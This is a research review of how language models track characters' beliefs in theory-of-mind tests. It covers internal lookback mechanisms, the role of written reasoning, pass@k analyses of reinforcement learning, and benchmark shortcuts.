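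As Llama-3-70B reads the story, it labels each character, object and drink by order of appearance. Carla is the second character, the cup is the second object and coffee is the second drink. The model stores these three labels together at the word "coffee". When the question mentions Carla and the cup, the model uses their labels to look back to this place and retrieve the drink's label, "second". The researchers call this a binding lookback. In the next step, the answer lookback, the model uses that label to retrieve the word "coffee".

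The evidence comes from copying the network's internal activity from a new story into the original. In the new story, Carla first fills her cup with tea, then Bob fills his bottle with water. The right answer is "coffee" for the original story and "tea" for the new one. But copying the activity at the final token, at any layer from 34 to 52, made the model answer "beer" for the original story.

"Beer" is wrong for both stories, but it is the first drink in the original. The copied activity therefore seems to have represented "the first drink", which the model then found in the story it was reading. When the researchers copied activity from after layer 56, the answer was "tea" in all 80 cases. By that layer, the model had already retrieved the word itself.

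Some of the stories say whether one character can see what the other does. If Carla can see Bob, she knows what is in the bottle. The researchers took a story in which she cannot see him, where the right answer is "unknown", and copied in activity from a story in which she can. The model then named the drink if they copied either the activity at the sentence about who can see whom, in layers 10 to 23, or the activity at the question, after layer 31. Between layers 23 and 31 they had to copy both, which suggests that the model was using the question to look back at that sentence.

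A single pass can thus connect people with what they did, account for what they could see, and retrieve their beliefs. In an earlier version of the study, Prakash and colleagues report that Llama-3-70B answered 95.7% of questions correctly when the characters could not see each other and 99% when the story said who could see whom.

However, each character in these stories acts only once and nothing changes afterwards, so nobody's belief goes out of date. The mechanism also appeared in BigToM, a separate set of belief stories, but the main experiments don't show how a model updates a belief over several events.

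The lookbacks also have to happen in order, because the answer lookback uses the label that the binding lookback retrieves. Together they run from about layer 20 to layer 56. A question that required many more lookbacks in a row might use up the remaining layers. A model that wrote down an intermediate result could start the next lookback with all its layers available.

### When beliefs change more often

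Ackerman made the game's scenarios harder in two ways to test how models cope with more to track. One set had more events but no more changes in what the players knew or believed. The other had more of these changes, and Ackerman compared it with scenarios that had the same number of events but fewer changes. In one kind of scenario with extra changes, somebody moves an object while B is out of the room, which makes B's belief about its location false, and a later move makes that belief true again.

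For models without thinking, extra events had small and inconsistent effects, but certain kinds of extra changes lowered accuracy. Ackerman takes this as suggestive evidence that models hold other players' mental states in something like a limited working memory during a single pass. Accuracy seems to depend on how many beliefs the models have to update, not on how long the story is.

But a model could show the same pattern without running out of memory. For example, it might tell B the contents whenever they have changed since B left. This rule works in simple scenarios but fails when a later move makes B's belief true again, so extra changes would lower accuracy by creating such cases.

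The comparison with working memory also blurs two possible limits, one on how many beliefs a model can store and one on how many updates it can make in sequence. A person listening to a story has to remember it, but a language model can look back at the whole text at any time. It may have room for the beliefs but be unable to make enough updates in the right order. One could test storage by adding characters who each have one belief, and serial updating by changing one character's belief many times. Ackerman's experiment compares only more changes with fewer, so it can't separate the two limits or locate either one.

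The results for thinking models are harder to explain by a limit on what fits into a single pass. These models can write down every change, yet extra changes lowered their accuracy about other players too. Writing the changes down may have reduced the problem without removing it. Extra events also affected thinking models, perhaps because, as Ackerman suggests, the additional text gave them more opportunities to reason their way into errors.

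### More computation or useful notes?

Researchers can test whether thinking helps through extra computation or through what the model writes by having the model produce meaningless filler, such as a row of dots, before it answers. The model then runs extra passes but writes nothing useful. Li and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which models did no better with dots than when they answered directly, even though the number of dots matched the number of tokens needed to solve the problem.

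Their theory offers an explanation. Dots are the same whatever the model has calculated, so they carry no result back to the first layer. They let the model do more calculations in parallel, but they don't lengthen the chain of dependent steps. That leaves open whether dots would help with a task that needs more parallel work, and how the reasoning models developed since 2022 would use them.

Unlike ordinary models, looped transformers can do extra serial computation without words, by running the same layers several times before writing anything. According to *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025), they can carry out any deterministic computation that written steps allow, using as many repetitions as there would be written steps.

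The opposite experiment gives the model useful notes but no time to think. Ackerman's list of who believes what comes close to this, since thinking models usually write out something similar before they act. With the list, the capable models got nearly every True vs False Belief trial right without thinking, so they evidently needed few or no extra passes to use it. SimpleToM provides similar evidence by reminding models of their own earlier answer while they still have the whole story.

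On this evidence, extra passes probably help in the game mainly by producing the notes. If so, the effect of computation is hard to separate from the effect of the notes' content, because working out what to write takes computation. Lee found something comparable with the room swaps. When a program combined the swaps and the models only had to list them, all seven models tested both ways solved every 1,000-event story, and six of them used no reasoning tokens.

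But a model may also write good notes and not use them. Some older evidence suggests that the content of written reasoning can matter less than expected. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which worked examples in the prompt improved performance even when their reasoning steps were wrong. Those steps, however, were not part of the model's own trace.

A more direct test would edit the trace. In the orange scenario, Claude Opus 4.6 writes that B was there when C put the orange in the bag, and then passes. A researcher could change this sentence to "B had already left", keep the story the same, and let the model continue. If the model now told B about the orange, the sentence must have influenced its choice. If it still passed, it might have relied on the story instead, or detected that the sentence was false.

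Repeating the whole scenario in the prompt would be another useful test. Information about who will have to answer and which container matters isn't available when the model first processes the events, but it would be when the model processes the second copy, so the model could pick out the relevant events without writing anything. Ackerman's experiments don't include dots, repeated scenarios or edited traces, so nobody yet knows how much of the benefit in this game comes from extra computation alone and how much depends on what the model writes.

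## Does reasoning training add ability or make existing ability more reliable?

Most of the evidence so far compares a model's answers with and without thinking. But the training that produces reasoning models also changes their weights. This training could enable a model to work out beliefs it never got right before, or make it more consistent on those it already got right some of the time.

De Haan and colleagues favour the explanation that reasoning training makes existing ability more reliable, which they call robustness. They tested Claude, GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 3 mini on first- and second-order Sally-Anne stories and three other sets of questions. In the Strange Stories test, the model has to explain why a character says something that isn't literally true, such as a joke, a white lie or a double bluff. The Imposing Memory test has true-or-false questions about a long story, some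 on nested mental states and some on plain facts. The last set contains altered stories, modelled on ones that Tomer Ullman used in 2023 to show that small changes made GPT-3 fail. The researchers wrote new versions because later models may have seen Ullman's in training.

Claude was the only model whose thinking they could turn off completely. The table shows its average scores, in per cent.

| Test | Thinking off | Thinking on |
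|---|---|---|
| Sally-Anne, both orders | 100 | 100 |
| Strange Stories | 95 | 95 |
| Imposing Memory | 92 | 100 |
| Altered stories | 50 | 71 |

In one altered story, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, closes it, labels it "nike shoes" himself and then reads the label. With thinking off, Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains Nike shoes. When the researchers asked why, it changed its answer to toys and received half a mark. The whole gap between thinking on and thinking off on the altered stories comes from six such half marks, given for answers that were nearly right or that Claude later corrected.

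This fits the robustness account, because Claude could apparently reach the right answer but didn't do so reliably. But asking "Why?" may have hinted that the first answer was wrong. Claude's second reply begins "You're right to question this!", and because there were only two likely answers, switching was enough to get the right one.

The samples are also very small. Only 14 questions are about altered stories, and each seems to have had one graded answer, so the gap is three marks out of 14. On these questions, Claude with thinking off could also write an explanation alongside its answer.

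The main problem, which de Haan and colleagues acknowledge, is that Claude with thinking off is still not a base model. The robustness account is a claim about training, so this comparison can't test it, even with a larger sample. The researchers also cite reasoning models' high scores on FANToM, but GPT-4o scored about as high with a step-by-step prompt.

### Two stories that defeated nearly every model

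Two of the altered stories were much harder than the rest. In one, Adu puts a flower in a transparent bag of water and leaves for school. Lin then moves it to an aquarium. The expected answer is that Adu will look in the aquarium, because he can see the flower as soon as he walks in. In the other, Adu leaves the flower on top of a chest and Lin moves it to the top of a suitcase, where it is again in plain view. GPT-5 got half marks for the aquarium story, and every other score on these two stories was zero.

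De Haan and colleagues suggest that people solve these stories by picturing the room, whereas a model has to work out what Adu can see from words like "transparent" and "on". The models may instead have recognised a familiar plot and given its usual answer. Claude's reasoning summary for the suitcase story contains the phrase "a classic false belief task" and gives the chest as the answer.

The models don't always follow the familiar plot, though. All the reasoning models answered correctly in a third version, where Lin phones Adu to tell him about the move. That version states explicitly what Adu learns, while the model has to infer it in the other two. Those two hard stories also include the statement that Adu doesn't know what happened while he was away, which makes the outdated location a more reasonable answer than the scoring implies.

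### Many attempts at the same problem

De Haan and colleagues support the claim that training mainly adds reliability with a study of subjects other than theory of mind. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models' performance on mathematics, programming and problems that include images before and after reinforcement learning. It used pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is right.

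Training can raise pass@1 without raising pass@100. Suppose a test has 100 problems. Before training, a model has a 10% chance per attempt of solving each of 80 problems and no chance of solving the other 20. After training, it has a 60% chance per attempt on each of 70 problems and no chance on the other 30.

| Attempts (k) | Before training (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 | 42.0 |
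| 10 | 52.1 | 70.0 |
| 20 | 70.3 | 70.0 |
| 100 | 80.0 | 70.0 |

The trained model is five times as likely as the untrained model to be right on a single attempt. But with 20 or more attempts, the untrained model solves more problems, because training made the model reliable on most problems and left it unable to solve ten that it used to solve occasionally.

To measure pass@k, researchers usually draw a larger number of answers, n, and count how many are right, c. They then calculate the chance that a random selection of k answers includes at least one of the right ones:

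pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For example, if one of four answers is right, three of the six possible pairs leave it out, so pass@2 is ½. The model's score is the average of these values over all the problems.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models. Reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-7B's pass@1 on a set of olympiad-level problems from 10.2% to 28.3% but lowered its pass@256 from 69.1% to 63.9%. On AIME24, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. A trained version solved 19 of those 23 and none of the other seven.

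The evidence that training added no new solutions is stronger than the evidence that it removed existing ones. With less training, pass@256 on the olympiad problems stayed within about two points of the base model's score for all six training algorithms and was slightly higher for three.

Guessing could inflate the base model's score. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right answer about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems each model solved. With one ambiguous case excluded, the base model reasoned validly at least once on five of six AIME24 problems, and the trained model on four of six.

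This training favours answers that score better than the model's other attempts at the same problem, which helps explain the result. If every attempt is wrong, they all score the same and the model learns nothing from that problem, so it can learn only from solutions it already produces now and then.

Training on a stronger model's reasoning works differently, because the stronger model supplies solutions that the weaker one might never find. A Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces beat its base model at every k. This kind of training can evidently add ability, at least in mathematics. This matters for the earlier comparisons because Qwen3-8B learned its two modes from larger models.

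Yue and colleagues leave open whether much more reinforcement learning would eventually take a model beyond what its base model can do. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that it can when the training follows a curriculum, a planned progression of problems. In principle, training on easier problems could help the model sometimes solve harder ones, which would give it something to learn from. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* is closer to Yue and colleagues' position, as its title suggests.

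### Applying the argument to theory of mind

No published study appears to compare pass@k for a reasoning model and its base model on theory-of-mind tasks. De Haan and colleagues suggest using DeepSeek-R1 and the base version of V3, but until someone runs that comparison, the robustness account rests on an analogy with mathematics.

Even a clear result would answer only part of the question. Yue and colleagues let the base models write out their reasoning too, so their experiments show what training adds to a model that can already reason in writing, but not what the same model could do in a single pass. Training might only make existing abilities more reliable, while the written steps still make new computations possible.

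A fuller test would also measure how often all k answers are right. If a model's chance of answering a question correctly rises from 60% to 95%, the chance of at least one right answer in five rises only from 99% to almost 100%, while the chance that all five are right rises from 8% to 77%. The robustness account predicts a large gain in how often all k answers are right and hardly any in how often at least one is.

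### Training models on belief questions

Another approach is to train models on theory-of-mind questions and see what they learn. In *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained five Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on 3,200 such questions. Most of the questions were generated in the style of HiToM, and none were above the third order.

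They trained each model in two ways. In reinforcement learning, the model wrote some reasoning and then an answer, and earned points for a correct answer and for the right format. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to reproduce the correct answers, with no reasoning. The table gives accuracy in per cent on 600 new fourth-order questions.

| Model | Untrained | Reinforcement learning | Supervised fine-tuning |
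|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 23.8 | 85.8 | 88.2 |
| 1.5B | 25.2 | 89.3 | 86.2 |
| 3B | 27.5 | 88.2 | 92.7 |
| 7B | 28.8 | 82.8 | 94.0 |
| 7B, long-context version | 17.8 | 94.5 | 93.7 |

GPT-4o scored 46.2% on the same questions. Supervised fine-tuning matched or outperformed reinforcement learning for three of the five models, but it reduced scores on a mathematics test almost to zero, perhaps because the models had learned to answer without working anything out. Reinforcement learning left the larger models' mathematics scores almost unchanged.

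With reinforcement learning, the smaller models became more accurate while their responses grew shorter, a pattern Lu and colleagues call reasoning collapse. The 1.5B model's accuracy on HiToM rose from 40.7% to 79.2% as its responses became 88.4% shorter.

One of their examples begins with a tomato in a red envelope and five people in the room. Ella leaves first, and others then move the tomato and leave in turn. The question is where Gracie thinks William thinks Benjamin thinks Ella thinks the tomato is. The long-context 7B model went through the moves and who had seen them. The 0.5B model copied the words "reasoning process here" from its instructions where its reasoning should have gone, then gave the correct answer, the red envelope.

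The 3B model fits this description less well. Its responses also became shorter, but GPT-4.1's rating of their coherence and accuracy rose from 0.423 to 0.598 out of 1 after training. The long-context 7B model's rating rose from 0.515 to 0.717. Lu and colleagues give no ratings for the two smallest models.

The researchers also gave the trained models' reasoning to GPT-4o-mini, which scored 30.5% on the fourth-order questions by itself. It scored 91.8% with the long-context 7B model's reasoning, or 77.3% without the concluding sentence. With the 3B model's reasoning, it scored 76.2%, or 55.8% without the concluding sentence. The larger model's reasoning was evidently more useful, though a trace can reveal the answer before its last sentence.

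### A rule that makes deep questions easy

A model with half a billion parameters is unlikely to be tracking four levels of nested beliefs without writing out its reasoning, so there may be an easier way to answer these questions. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (Zhong, Lai and colleagues, 2026) reports that a simple rule based on where the object was when a particular character left correctly answers 95% of HiToM questions, and 99% of the third- and fourth-order ones.

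If people leave a room one at a time, never come back and tell each other nothing, the right answer is the object's location when the first of the people named in the question left, however many names there are. In the tomato story, that person is Ella, so the answer is the red envelope. In such stories, the rule gives the same answer as careful belief tracking, but a model can follow it without representing anybody's beliefs.

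This could also explain a result in Sarangi and Salam (2025), *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, which trained Qwen2.5-7B on HiToM with reinforcement learning. One version, trained only on fourth-order questions, became worse at the supposedly easiest questions. Suppose it had learned to give the object's location when the first of the five people left. It would be right whenever the question named that person, and sometimes by luck when it named someone else. The table compares this rule's expected accuracy, assuming questions name people at random, with the model's actual accuracy.

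| Order of the question | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the first person to leave (%) | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 |
| Model's accuracy (%) | 35.0 | 52.5 | 73.3 | 85.8 |

The match is suggestive, but Sarangi and Salam didn't test this explanation, and some HiToM stories are more complicated, with characters coming back or talking to each other. Sarangi and Salam do conclude that the model exploited patterns in the data. Before training, it scored 65.8% on first-order questions and 34.2% on fourth-order ones.

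The gains from training also didn't transfer. Sarangi and Salam trained seven versions of the model on different combinations of HiToM, FANToM and ExploreToM, another set of generated stories. On OpenToM, a benchmark none of them had seen, the seven versions scored between 56.9% and 61.8%, while the untrained model scored 59.2% with a step-by-step prompt. Training on one type of FANToM question raised accuracy on that type from 27.0% to 91.5%, but the same model scored 40.9% on questions that asked for a list of people who knew something, slightly below the untrained model's 43.0%.

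### Training without the obvious shortcuts

Zhong and colleagues checked eight benchmarks for shortcuts by having a language model propose simple rules and testing how well those rules did. They also looked for superficial features that gave away the right answer option. Four benchmarks failed, including HiToM and ExploreToM. The researchers then trained Qwen2.5 models on the other four, using supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning with thinking, and reinforcement learning in which the model had to answer immediately. These are the average scores on OpenToM, in per cent.

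| Training | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6 | 46.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 77.4 | 83.1 |
| Reinforcement learning, answer only | 60.1 | 78.7 |
| Reinforcement learning, with thinking | 83.0 | 89.1 |

On these benchmarks, reinforcement learning with thinking gave the best results. But when the 7B model was trained on ExploreToM, this method scored 94.3% and the other two about 96%. Zhong and colleagues think that shortcuts largely explain why Lu and colleagues found supervised fine-tuning so effective.

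Thinking helped most on questions about characters' attitudes and on second-order questions. More than half of the 7B model's 10.4-point advantage over answer-only training came from attitude questions, such as whether Matthew will be pleased that somebody moved his bananas out of reach. The model scored 76% on these after reinforcement learning with thinking and 36% after reinforcement learning without it, which is close to chance for three options. Compared with supervised fine-tuning, thinking didn't improve scores on first-order questions but raised them by about ten points on second-order ones.

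The trained models were also more robust, in roughly de Haan and colleagues' sense. When Zhong and colleagues made small edits that reversed the right answer, such as changing "like" to "dislike", the OpenToM score of the 7B model trained with thinking fell from 89.1% to 81.2%, while that of the model trained by supervised fine-tuning fell from 83.1% to 66.0%.

After training on OpenToM with thinking, the 7B model also improved on other benchmarks, gaining 2.9 points on ToMATO and 9 on ExploreToM. With supervised fine-tuning instead, it lost 10.7 points on ToMATO. Sarangi and Salam's negative result may therefore be due more to their training data than to reinforcement learning itself. But the gain on ToMATO is small, and the check's failure to find a simple rule doesn't prove that none exists.

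When Zhong and colleagues trained the 7B model only on first-order questions, its accuracy on second-order questions rose from 45.7% to 74.3%. The training might have added a new skill, or the untrained model might already have answered correctly in some of its attempts. Giving the untrained model the trained model's reasoning, without the final answer, raised its OpenToM score from 46.4% to 74.7%, so it could evidently use good reasoning that it rarely produced itself. The researchers don't report pass@k (the share of questions a model gets right at least once in k attempts), or how accurate the model trained to think is when it has to answer immediately.

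### Answers without any thinking

*Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) tested reasoning models without letting them think first. The study used 192 versions of 12 false-belief stories on 17 open models, many of which had versions from before and after the later stages of training. The researchers compared the probabilities each model gave to an object's old and new locations as the next word. The models wrote nothing, so differences between versions of the same model come from training alone.

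In one story, Ed puts his keys in the hall and Seana moves them to the study, either with or without Ed seeing. The model has to complete the last sentence, which is either "Ed thinks the keys are in the" or "Ed goes to get the keys from the". The correct location is the same for both endings, but accuracy differed greatly between them. The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of three base models from the fully open OLMo 2 family.

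| Model | False belief, "goes to get" | False belief, "thinks" | True belief, "goes to get" | True belief, "thinks" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 4.2 | 56.2 | 100.0 | 68.8 |
| 13B | 54.2 | 93.8 | 89.6 | 18.8 |
| 32B | 83.3 | 97.9 | 75.0 | 35.4 |

Across all the models, larger ones did better on false beliefs but worse on true ones. The word "thinks" also improved results on false beliefs and worsened them on true ones. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that this comes from how people use the word. Somebody who says Ed thinks the keys are in the hall often means that they aren't, since otherwise "knows" would be more natural. The models seem to have learned this association so well that it can outweigh what happened in the story.

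An intervention inside OLMo 2 7B supports this. The researchers calculated the typical difference in the network's activity between the two endings. When they subtracted it while the model processed true-belief stories ending in "thinks", accuracy went up. They also searched the OLMo training data and found no sign of the test stories, so the models had not simply memorised the answers.

Training models to reason made the wording matter more, while training them to follow instructions made it matter somewhat less. Reasoning models were more accurate than base models on false-belief stories that ended in "thinks". The estimated effects of reasoning training were much less favourable on false-belief stories that ended in "goes to get" and on true-belief stories. This looks more like a stronger tendency to expect a false belief when the wording suggests one than a general gain in reliability.

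The finding about reasoning models comes from only two families, OLMo 3 and Qwen3, and they had to answer without the thinking they were trained to do. Thinking first might correct the bias, but it might also strengthen it, since o3-mini did worse on true-belief stories the more it thought, and Claude gave the classic false-belief answer about a flower in plain view. Running the same 192 stories with thinking turned on would help settle this.
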